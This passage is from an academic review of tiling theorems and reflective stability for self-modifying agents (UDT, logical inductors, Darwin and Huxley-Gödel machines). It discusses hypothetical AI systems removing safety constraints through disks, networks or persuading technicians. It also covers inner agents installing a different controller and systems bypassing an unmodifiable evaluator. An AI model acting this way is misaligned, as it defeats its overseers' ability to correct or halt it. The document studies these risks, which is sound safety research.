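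Exploration, the usual remedy for actions that never get tried, doesn't help here. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* tries to prove a related result for an agent that maximizes expected utility, and notes that exploration steps break the proof. The proof requires the chosen action to be at least as good as the alternatives, and a random action might not be. But without exploration, the agent may never correct a false belief about what a rewrite would do, because it never tries the rewrite.

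Finally, the agent needs a complete memory of its actions. A logical inductor doesn't search for the sentences that describe its own situation. After fifty turns there are more than a quadrillion possible histories, and efficient traders might never find the sentence about the actual one, so Eisenstat gives them the record of past actions. If the agent remembered only its latest actions and assumed that it had earlier acted "like myself", it could trust its later selves only as far as that memory allowed. A later self that had forgotten when it began trying out the timetable would mistake the actions the timetable dictated for its own choices, so the present self couldn't rely on its judgement.

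### Self-modification as an entry in a policy

An updateless agent should cope better with predictors, because it already acts as it would have wanted to commit to acting. Demski and colleagues knew of no earlier published tiling theorem for updateless decision theory (UDT).

In this model, a policy is a list of entries, each pairing an observation with an action. The observation includes everything the agent remembers. Some actions are *self-modifying*, meaning that taking one forces certain other entries in the list. Each self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but changes nothing. For example, if the action is a robot rewiring its circuits with a soldering iron, the counterpart is the robot pretending to do so.

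To find the *effective policy*, we replace every self-modifying action with its twin and write the forced entries into the list ourselves. Take the deal between the two valleys, in which the neighbour offers a hundred units of storage only to a controller that would have given up ten. Suppose the controller can weld a relay at noon that will force it to help in the evening:

| Observation | Policy as written | Effective policy |
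|---|---|---|
| Noon | Weld the relay | Pretend to weld the relay |
| Evening, neighbour needs help | Refuse | Help |

Both policies lead to the same visible behaviour. If a forced entry is itself self-modifying, we repeat the replacement until no self-modifying actions remain. This has to end with a single result, so the decision problem can't include two actions that force the same entry differently if the order of replacement changes the result. Every modification must also be certain to work.

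The theorems also need a *fairness* assumption. A fair environment can punish agents for walking east, because any agent can walk in another direction, but it can't punish them for being written in C++ instead of Python. Demski and colleagues make this precise by requiring two policies with the same effective policy to have the same expected utility.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since an environment could otherwise punish agents simply for keeping their decision procedure. But it excludes some realistic cases, such as a neighbour who opens the controller's housing and makes the offer only if the relay is welded, even though an unwelded controller would also have helped. That controller has a good reason to weld the relay, and the theorems don't apply to it. Demski's essay *coherent care* builds a similar restriction into the definition of a decision problem, which may run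 the agent's decision procedure on any situation but may not read its source code.

### A theorem with almost nothing to prove

The theorem for UDT 1.1 shows that, under the fairness assumption, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. This is because it compares whole policies, and any self-modifying policy has the same expected utility as its effective policy, which contains no self-modification.

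The word "strictly" matters because the agent may still weld the relay if doing so is as good as simply helping in the evening. The theorem therefore doesn't establish reflective stability in the stricter sense, which requires an agent to build only successors that think as it does.

Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying for another reason. UDT 1.1 settles every entry in one calculation, so the agent never has to trust one decision when making another. Even if the agent repeats the calculation in the evening, it isn't reasoning about a later self whose choice it can't foresee.

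### When separate decisions have to coordinate

UDT 1.0 chooses each entry separately and remains uncertain about the others, so a theorem about it could satisfy the Vingean principle. But it can have a good reason to modify itself. In the game with two buttons, which pays $10 for green twice and $5 for red twice, an agent that is 90% sure of pressing red on the other turn expects $4.50 from red and $1 from green. A third option, "press green and force myself to press green on the other turn", would be worth $10. UDT 1.0 would take it, and would then act as UDT 1.1 would have.

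A theorem about UDT 1.0 therefore has to rule out such traps. The simplest way is to assume that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's actual policy, each of its entries also looks at least as good when judged alone. The button game violates this assumption because pressing green twice is the best policy, but green looks worse than red on either turn.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose UDT 1.0 strictly prefers to weld the relay at noon. Fairness implies that its effective policy is as good as its actual one. The coordination assumption then implies that pretending to weld, which is the effective policy's entry for noon, looks at least as good to the agent as welding. So the agent doesn't strictly prefer to weld, which contradicts the supposition.

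Demski and colleagues reject this as an explanation of trust. The agent trusts itself because the theorem assumes that the agent considers its own decisions good, not because of anything about how it decides.

### Reasoning about a choice one has not made

Their main theorem replaces that assumption with weaker ones about particular pairs of decisions. For the controller, the pair consists of the action at noon and the action in the evening. The theorem has five conditions:

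- *Limited Self-Modification.* A self-modifying action forces exactly one entry, for some other observation, and the forced action isn't self-modifying.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness.* Welding the relay has the same expected utility as pretending to weld it and helping in the evening anyway.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax.* (The argmax is whichever option has the highest value.) Take the pair of actions with the highest expected utility. Suppose the controller knows only that in the evening it will take the action belonging to that pair, whichever it is. With the best choice at noon, it must still expect at least as much utility as the best pair offers.
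- *Action Coordination.* The controller is certain that the evening action that looks best when judged alone is the one that belongs to the best pair.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure.* The controller is certain that it will do whatever UDT 1.0 selects, though it may not know what that is.

The proof starts with the expected utility of welding the relay at noon and finds quantities that are equal or larger.

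1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, welding is worth the same as pretending to weld and helping in the evening.
2. That is at most what the controller could get by helping in the evening and taking the best ordinary action at noon.
3. That is at most the value of the best pair, since the best pair may include a better evening action than helping.
4. By Faith in Joint Argmax, that is at most what the controller expects from the best ordinary action at noon followed by "the evening action from the best pair".
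5. By Action Coordination, the controller can replace "the evening action from the best pair" with "the evening action that looks best alone".
6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the controller already knows that it will take that action, so it can drop the condition. What remains is the expected utility of the best ordinary action at noon.

Welding is therefore no better than some action that leaves the controller as it is. In symbols, if *m* is any self-modifying action available at observation o,

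E(utility given that σ(o) = *m*) ≤ max E(utility given that σ(o) = *a*),

where the maximum covers all the actions *a* that aren't self-modifying.

Unlike the other theorems for UDT, this one describes an agent that reasons about its own decision procedure without knowing what the procedure will recommend. An earlier version of the proof assumed that knowing one action never changes which action is best elsewhere. That assumption is too strong, because it fails in the button game even when Action Coordination holds. Action Coordination holds there if the agent is certain to press green on both turns, but if the agent learned that it would press red on the other turn, red would become the better choice.

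### Knowing how good a choice will be

Faith in Joint Argmax is the weakest point of the theorem. Suppose the controller can secure a deal with its neighbour, which it values at 45 units of storage, by doing nothing at noon and helping in the evening. Welding the relay also gives 45. If the controller expects 45 from "do nothing now, then do whatever UDT 1.0 selects", it has no reason to weld. But if it suspects it might miscalculate in the evening, it may expect only 43 from doing nothing now. It will then weld the relay to gain the other two units.

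So the theorem excludes the situation in which a controller with limited time is most likely to modify itself. Demski and colleagues make this criticism themselves, comparing the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing which move it is. They call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. Deep Blue's programmers could expect a strong move without knowing which one, but they couldn't have said exactly how strong it would be.

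The condition is also an inequality, so an agent can satisfy it by overestimating how good its later choices will be, and the theorem doesn't distinguish this from justified self-trust.

Limited Self-Modification is a severe restriction too. Installing the replacement would change every later decision, not just one entry, so the theorem doesn't cover the controller's original choice. Demski and colleagues expect that this condition can be weakened considerably, but not removed for agents that learn. An agent can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change in any finite time, because they never end.

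The proof also uses expectations inside other expectations, since the agent has beliefs about what its own calculation will rank highest. The self-referential probabilities of 2013 could make this consistent, but no program can compute them. *Seeking Collaborators* points out that reflective oracles wouldn't solve this either, because an agent with one can look up its later actions and doesn't need to trust them.

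### When any action might damage the agent

Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), removes the separate class of self-modifying actions. The earlier theorems give the agent a list of such actions, each with a known and certain effect. In the new paper, the agent treats every action as having some chance of disrupting its computation. This is closer to the controller's situation, because opening a gate could flood the room that holds its computer, even if opening that gate isn't listed as a self-modifying action. Demski regards the result as an incremental improvement.

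The other new element is communication between different instances of a UDT agent. According to Demski's writing notes (abramdemski, 2025), Scott Garrabrant suggested this improvement to the theorems at a Carnegie Mellon University conference where Demski gave a talk on tiling. The first informal proof was wrong, and Demski discarded several drafts of a formal version.

The button game shows why communication might help. If the agent could leave itself a note after pressing green, its second decision would be easy, because red would then pay nothing and green would pay $10. Knowing it would respond to the note this way, the agent would also have a reason to press green on the first turn, without needing to force its later choice.

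### Treating a change of mind as an observation

None of these UDT theorems describes an agent that learns by thinking. To extend them to such an agent, Demski and colleagues treat the agent's complete list of current prices as its observation. This requires probabilities for sentences that are too long for the inductor to have priced.

Eisenstat's construction for supplying them, *Bayesian logical induction*, starts with a logical inductor whose prices obey the basic laws of probability every day. Each day, a sentence is either *small*, meaning the market prices it, or *large*, meaning no trader has traded it yet. The construction sets the prices of large sentences by the following rules.

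1. Small sentences keep their market prices, rounded so that only finitely many price lists are possible on any day.
2. If the agent supposes that a certain list will be the market's list on some later day, it adopts that list's probabilities.
3. If it supposes two such lists for different days, it adopts those of the later one.
4. Today's price of any sentence must equal the average of its prices on tomorrow's possible lists, weighted by how likely each list is.

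Suppose the controller is 70% confident today that the dam will hold, and tomorrow's list will put this at either 90% or 40%. By the fourth rule, the first list must have a probability of 60%, because

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%.

If the price is 90% the next day, the controller can describe the change as an ordinary Bayesian update on the sentence "today's list is this one". A policy can then have an entry for each possible list, just as it had one for each observation.

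Changing the prices of large sentences doesn't make the market exploitable if the number of small sentences grows faster than any polynomial, because an efficient trader then never gets as far as betting on the large ones.

The rules allow a poor solution in which the agent is certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's. The weighted average is then correct, but if the prices change, the agent can't update on the change because it gave that event probability zero. A logical inductor learns that its prices change, so its small beliefs would contradict its large ones. Demski and colleagues conclude that the construction needs further conditions to connect the small beliefs to the large ones.

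They propose two. *Real-value coherence* requires expected values to add up, so that the expected inflow from two rivers together is the sum of the expected inflow from each. *Universal instantiation*, suggested by Martín Soto, requires an agent that believes a general claim to believe each instance at least as strongly, even when the instance is a large sentence. If the controller is 95% confident that opening every gate floods the town whatever its price list, it must be at least 95% confident of this for any particular list.

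UDT 1.0 needs such beliefs because it has to evaluate sentences of the form "if my price list is this one, I open the gates", which are always large. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some version of these conditions would give a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 with logical uncertainty. Demski's earlier work with Soto produced conditions under which one could define such an agent, but the agent wasn't very good and no tiling theorem followed.

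*Tiling Without Omniscience* weakens Faith in Joint Argmax. If the agent underestimates its later choice by at most ε, a self-modification can look at most ε better than the best ordinary action, because the other steps of the proof don't enlarge the error. The paper then uses a boundedly rational inductive agent to argue that the average error shrinks to zero over many rounds. The argument requires either extra conditions on how the two decisions interact or a commitment to try every pair of ordinary actions infinitely often. The average can shrink to zero even if large errors keep occurring at longer and longer intervals, and a single one can lead the controller to install a bad replacement permanently.

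### Trust between two logical inductors

Demski and colleagues define trust between any two agent-moments, including moments of different agents. Whether a human can trust an AI depends on whether people who built it to a given design would have reason to wish it decided differently. Whether an AI trusts a human is a matter of *corrigibility*, meaning whether the AI would let people modify it or shut it down without trying to influence them either way.

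One description of this research programme begins with an agent trusting itself, which Demski considers the simpler case but already difficult. In 2026, Demski gave lower priority to the search for a perfect decision theory and turned to a model somewhat closer to what happens in leading AI laboratories. The model contains two logical inductors that update on what they learn, one representing human progress in science and philosophy and the other representing AI progress. Demski asks when one should trust the other.

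UDT's need for a prior is one reason to set it aside here. *coherent care* still argues that people who see no appeal in UDT are missing something, but it acknowledges that a decision problem doesn't come with a prior, so UDT has to supply one. This matters little if an agent already has a prior that covers everything it might encounter. It seems a more serious problem when the agents' concepts change, which Demski considers important for trust between humans and AIs, because a prior can't be used to rank policies by their effect on something it can't describe. One possible fix is for the agent to keep a prior alongside its current beliefs and revise both, as in open-minded updatelessness.

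The self-trust theorem for logical inductors applies only to later stages of the same inductor. For the controller and a replacement with its own market, the corresponding formula would be

P_controller(φ given that P_replacement(φ) > p) ≳ p.

The controller's market could learn to satisfy this for questions that are eventually answered. Suppose the replacement prices a thousand sentences at 90 cents, and 900 of them turn out to be true. If traders in the controller's market can read those prices, they can profit by copying them until the controller's own prices reflect them. But if a question is never answered, those traders are never paid, and the controller's market has no such record showing whether the replacement is right.

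## Should a decision procedure be required to have both properties?

Everyone in this debate thinks an agent should take account of what it works out. They disagree about whether it must also be reflectively stable, and there are two main arguments for requiring this. The first is that an engineer who expects a program to turn itself into a different kind of decision-maker could build that kind to begin with. Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, rejects this argument but states it well in *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* (2025), where he asks why we should build agents to update at all if they want to stop updating as soon as they can.

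The second argument is about security. *Seeking Collaborators* argues that if an AI would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its makers are in effect fighting it, because they must never give it the chance. Suppose the reservoir controller would rather not have a limit on how fast it may open the gates. Its engineers then have to stop it from removing the limit through the disk, the network cable or the technician who follows its maintenance advice. So it is wise to build constraints that the AI would keep, even if nobody plans to let it edit itself.

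These arguments support different requirements. Security requires only the safety features to last, so the controller could keep its speed limit while changing much of the rest of its reasoning. The argument from consistency requires the whole decision rule to last, which is much harder to achieve.

### Advice for one choice, or a design for an agent

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher Will MacAskill denies that a theory of choice has to recommend itself. He compares it to chess. Checkmate decides who has won, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will do worse than one who remembers that rooks are worth more than bishops. Similarly, causal decision theory can be the right standard for judging acts even if people do better by following some other rule. MacAskill would apply the standard separately to acts, characters and anything else one evaluates.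 Defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma can then be the right act even if it is better to be the sort of person who cooperates, for instance because others can tell what sort of person one is. On this view, an agent that follows causal decision theory does not reveal a fault in the theory by rewriting itself before Newcomb's predictor acts.

MacAskill's main example is a choice between two boxes. Taking the left one sets off a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and taking the right one costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take the right box. If she had predicted the left box, she would not have put a bomb in it. Functional decision theory recommends the left box even though the agent can see the bomb. He thinks this breaks the basic rule that someone who is certain of the outcomes should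 choose the best one.

Demski replied in the comments that the story describes the choice only from the point of view of someone who has already seen the bomb. He says that judging a decision theory also requires knowing how agents get into the situation. Of a trillion trillion agents disposed to take the left box, about one burns and the others each save $100. That makes the disposition a good one to build, but MacAskill asked what the one unlucky agent should do.

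Others treat these as separate questions. On Demski's reading, the decision theorist Daniel Herrmann holds that updateless theories evaluate policies while the older theories evaluate actions. In *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, Wyeth distinguishes three levels: action theory concerns the best action, policy theory the best policy when the environment may read it, and agent theory the best way to build an agent physically, taking into account its limits on computation. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) takes the difficult cases out of decision theory and treats them as something like cooperation with one's past self.

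In *coherent care*, published in February 2026, Demski argues against settling the matter this way. His first argument is that some decision problems have defects that one can't see by looking at a single choice. In the Smoking Lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking is harmless. Causal decision theory therefore recommends smoking to anyone who enjoys it. But if a whole population followed this advice, people would smoke with or without the lesion, and smoking would no longer be a sign of cancer. So a causal decision theorist who knows how she decides can't believe that the statistics apply to people like her. The beliefs in the problem are consistent taken alone, and the fault appears only when one puts a whole decision procedure into the problem and works out what would happen.

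Demski calls a problem *calibrated* for an agent if the agent's expectations match what happens. This complicates his case, because there are at least two ways to define such a match, and they favour different theories. Under the looser definition, a predictor may ask what the agent would do after an observation that never occurs. Updateless agents, which pay in counterfactual mugging, then do best. The stricter definition requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate every time the problem depends on its choice, so a predictor who imagines the agent must imagine one that knows it may be imaginary. An agent that updates then has the information it needs to choose well. Demski prefers the looser definition because it covers more cases, but thinks both capture something.

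In his other argument, he compares an agent to an animal, whose organs serve a common set of purposes. An agent's decisions mostly do too, so good advice to several parts of one agent should not set them against each other. In the deal between the two valleys, under causal decision theory, the controller should weld a relay at noon that will force it to help its neighbour, but should refuse to help in the evening if the relay isn't there. MacAskill can say that each piece of advice is right for its own moment. But the engineers are building one machine, and at noon it will work to prevent the choice it would otherwise make in the evening.

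This argument is weaker than it looks, because the agent may not have the same purpose at every moment. Demski allows that an agent may care only about the world it is actually in, and may treat the result of Omega's coin flip as part of its uncertainty about what it values. Such an agent can refuse to pay without being in conflict with itself. He says he hasn't fully worked out this idea.

MacAskill also points out that an agent can have reasons to change its decision theory even if the theory isn't flawed. If followers of functional decision theory were burned at the stake, for example, parents would hope that their children followed some other theory. He objects that defenders of functional decision theory appeal to "fair" problems without defining them. The tiling theorems of 2025 do include a definition of fairness, but even under that definition, stability is required only of designs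 for some environments, not of every theory of choice. MacAskill accepts that "what should we code into an AI?" is a real question, and he expects a messy answer that depends on the facts and the available computing power.

### Committing before knowing enough

Wyeth also takes the designer's point of view but rejects the argument from consistency. An agent that foresees Omega's offers has a reason to stop updating on *future* observations, but not to discard what it already knows. If it hears about the offer only after seeing how the coin landed, it may do best to keep its money. So the fact that agents would choose to become updateless doesn't show that their makers should have built them updateless from the start, with a prior from before they knew anything.

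The makers also know much about which world they live in, and they lose out if the agent makes sacrifices for imaginary worlds, such as the one ruled by lizards. Wyeth calls this a failure of alignment even if the agent becomes powerful, because its beliefs never fully merge with those of its makers. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* concludes that agents should keep updating at least until they know more than people do.

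In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Wyeth raises the same objection to relying on early beliefs about mathematics, and instead considers an evidential agent that makes commitments using everything it knows at the time. This agent doesn't tile, and it has a similar weakness if it can rewrite itself freely, since it might start rewriting itself in its first moments, when it knows almost nothing. But it might have to do a lot of mathematics before it found a reason to rewrite itself, and by then its commitments would be better informed.

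While such an agent learns, its makers can protect it by leaving it unable to modify itself until it reaches roughly human intelligence. They can also build it not to want to modify itself yet, either by giving it a prior that such changes are risky or by having it trust only its designers to edit its code. This second method makes the agent stable during the period that matters most, so Wyeth's complaint applies to locking in a whole decision rule too early and doesn't undermine the argument from security.

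### Testing changes instead of proving them

Another objection is that research on stability began with the wrong standard of evidence. The Gödel machine in Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* shows how demanding the standard of proof can be. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates the requirement that the machine, before rewriting itself, prove that switching now has higher utility than letting the proof search continue and produce some other rewrite later. This comparison includes every later rewrite, so Schmidhuber can show that an accepted change is globally optimal and not merely a small improvement. The guarantee holds only relative to the machine's initial axioms and utility function, and only for what those axioms can prove.

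*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) noted that nobody had built such a procedure, and proposed judging a change by its observed effect on performance. It acknowledged that changes chosen this way could be useless in a deceptive environment.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tried this with a program that writes software. It consists of a language model that never changes and a body of code around it, including tools for running commands and editing files. In each round:

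1. An outer program picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. It favours versions that score well and have produced few offspring, but every version has some chance.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code.
3. The outer program tests the new version on programming tasks, starting with ten and adding more if it does well. It keeps any version that runs and can still edit code.

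The main results after 80 rounds were as follows. SWE-bench and Polyglot are two standard sets of programming tasks.

| Test | First version | Best version found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
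| Polyglot, using the version developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

The improvements carry over to other models and tasks, so the program did more than memorize its tests. But the best Polyglot version did noticeably worse on the full set than on the 50 tasks used to guide the search, while the first version did about equally well on both. Picking the best of many candidates on a small sample usually produces this kind of gap, so the score used to approve a change tends to overstate its benefit.

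The family tree of the best SWE-bench version includes two changes, in rounds 4 and 56, that lowered the score. A rule that accepted only improvements would have rejected both, and no proof of immediate benefit could have justified them. Being able to keep such changes is a real advantage of using an archive and testing.

Zhang and colleagues assume that a version that is better at programming tasks will also be better at improving itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (ICLR 2026), Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues found that this is often false. A version that solves half of its tasks may produce versions that solve fewer, while a weaker version may have better descendants. They therefore rate a version by the scores of its descendants. They prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to reproduce what a Gödel machine would do in this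 setting. In practice, the program has to estimate it from the descendants produced so far.

Their method beat earlier ones on both sets of tasks with less computing time, and its best agent matched the best officially checked results of human-designed agents on a related benchmark. Scores have kept rising. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel machine on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 78.3% for a later system, though the two used different language models.

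These experiments show that a program can usefully rewrite itself without proving anything, but they give little evidence about whether it can trust a successor indefinitely. If the controller tests its replacement on 200 nights and sees no floods, it can rule out a failure rate above about 1.5% with 95% confidence. That rate could still mean five floods a year, and the limit applies only to nights like the ones tested. Rating a version by its descendants takes longer-term effects into account, but only for descendants that already exist and the tasks they have been given. No test that always halts can correctly judge every candidate.

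The experiments also don't measure reflective stability. The outer program decides which versions to keep, so no version has to choose whether to preserve its own decision procedure. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the tests leave out something people care about, such as safety, repeated self-modification could make the problem worse with each generation. They saw no sign of harmful behaviour in their runs, which took place in isolated environments with strict time limits.

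Demski has also moved away from proof, though not towards testing. In the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators*, he says he has lost interest in the Löbian approach because results based on probability seem likely to be strong enough and rely on solutions that look less suspicious. He also thinks maximizing expected value better describes how agents act. He would rather prove that a whole system has certain safety properties, and that these properties tile, than have an agent prove that each of its actions is safe. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents, perhaps with Payor's lemma in place of Löb's theorem. So the objection holds against agents that act only on proof, but not against people proving theorems about agents that act on probabilities.

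### Keeping one part out of reach

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't edit the program that picks parents and maintains the archive. In the same discussion, a reader suggested relying on a learning algorithm with a similarly fixed outer level. The AI it produces could still become very powerful, and it might be easier to argue that the AI will have desirable properties. The reader thought current deep learning already fits this description, since a fixed training rule adjusts the network's parameters.

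Demski asked how anyone would become confident that such a system doesn't fully improve itself. If people don't understand the trained algorithm, they can't rule out that it contains inner agents, which are processes with their own aims, and that some of those aims concern self-improvement. Suppose engineers train the controller with a fixed rule that rewards dry streets. The trained network might contain a planner that aims to put a different controller in charge and does so by writing software or persuading a technician, without changing the training rule.

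One could reply that training will eventually remove such processes. Demski answered that interesting learning systems take too long to converge for this to be very reassuring. The reader thought that good enough guarantees about the whole system would imply that its parts were too limited to improve themselves. But the reader agreed that aligning inner processes is very hard, and doubted that people could figure out how within two decades.

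A fixed outer level is still useful because it shortens the list of changes the agent can make, and trust is always relative to such a list. But it is hard to know that the list is complete, and there is pressure to make it longer. *Hyperagents* (2026) observes that the Darwin machine's fixed method for generating its own improvement instructions was designed for programming and limits it in other domains. It therefore lets agents edit the procedure that proposes and applies changes. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits this line of work with gains across several domains. Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest, which would protect the system only if the rest could not bypass it.

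### A plan for a different kind of AI

Wyeth's most direct challenge to this research is *Considering the Relevance of Computational Uncertainty for AI Safety*, a LessWrong post of November 2025. It argues that the case for tiling is left over from an earlier plan, in which people would write a small program they understood, and it would improve itself by reading and editing its own code. Such a program would need to trust successors whose computations it had specified but couldn't predict. Modern AI systems have enormous numbers of parameters that nobody can read. An AI that wanted to build a better successor would probably train one, much as people do now.

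Wyeth thinks that uncertainty about a neural network is, for practical purposes, ordinary scientific uncertainty. If a neuroscientist has a perfect recording of someone's brain but can't analyse all of it in time to predict the person's next word, she is in much the same position as if her instruments had been less precise. Similarly, people can run a network on any particular input, but they don't know which inputs it will meet. They can study it with experiments without first needing a theory of logical uncertainty, which Wyeth considers about as hard in full generality as the major problems of computational complexity. In *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, Wyeth also finds it hard to see how a logical inductor could improve by small continuous adjustments, as nearly all modern machine learning systems do.

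Wyeth then argues by induction that if people can align the first AI engineer that is smarter than they are, it should be able to align its own successor by similar means, and so on. Wyeth stresses that people still have to solve the first case themselves.

Much of this is right about the Löbian obstacle, which depends on an agent that acts on formal proofs, and Demski partly conceded the point when he changed direction. But the induction also needs its second step, which assumes that an aligned AI will want its successor to be aligned in the same way, and that it can judge whether it has succeeded with a system more capable than itself. Whether it will want this is a question about reflective stability, and an AI hands over control by training a successor as much as by editing a line of code. The neuroscientist can check her predictions against a person who will probably behave tomorrow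 much as he did today, but the AI engineer has to rely on its successor in situations that the successor will help to create, including the training of the next system.
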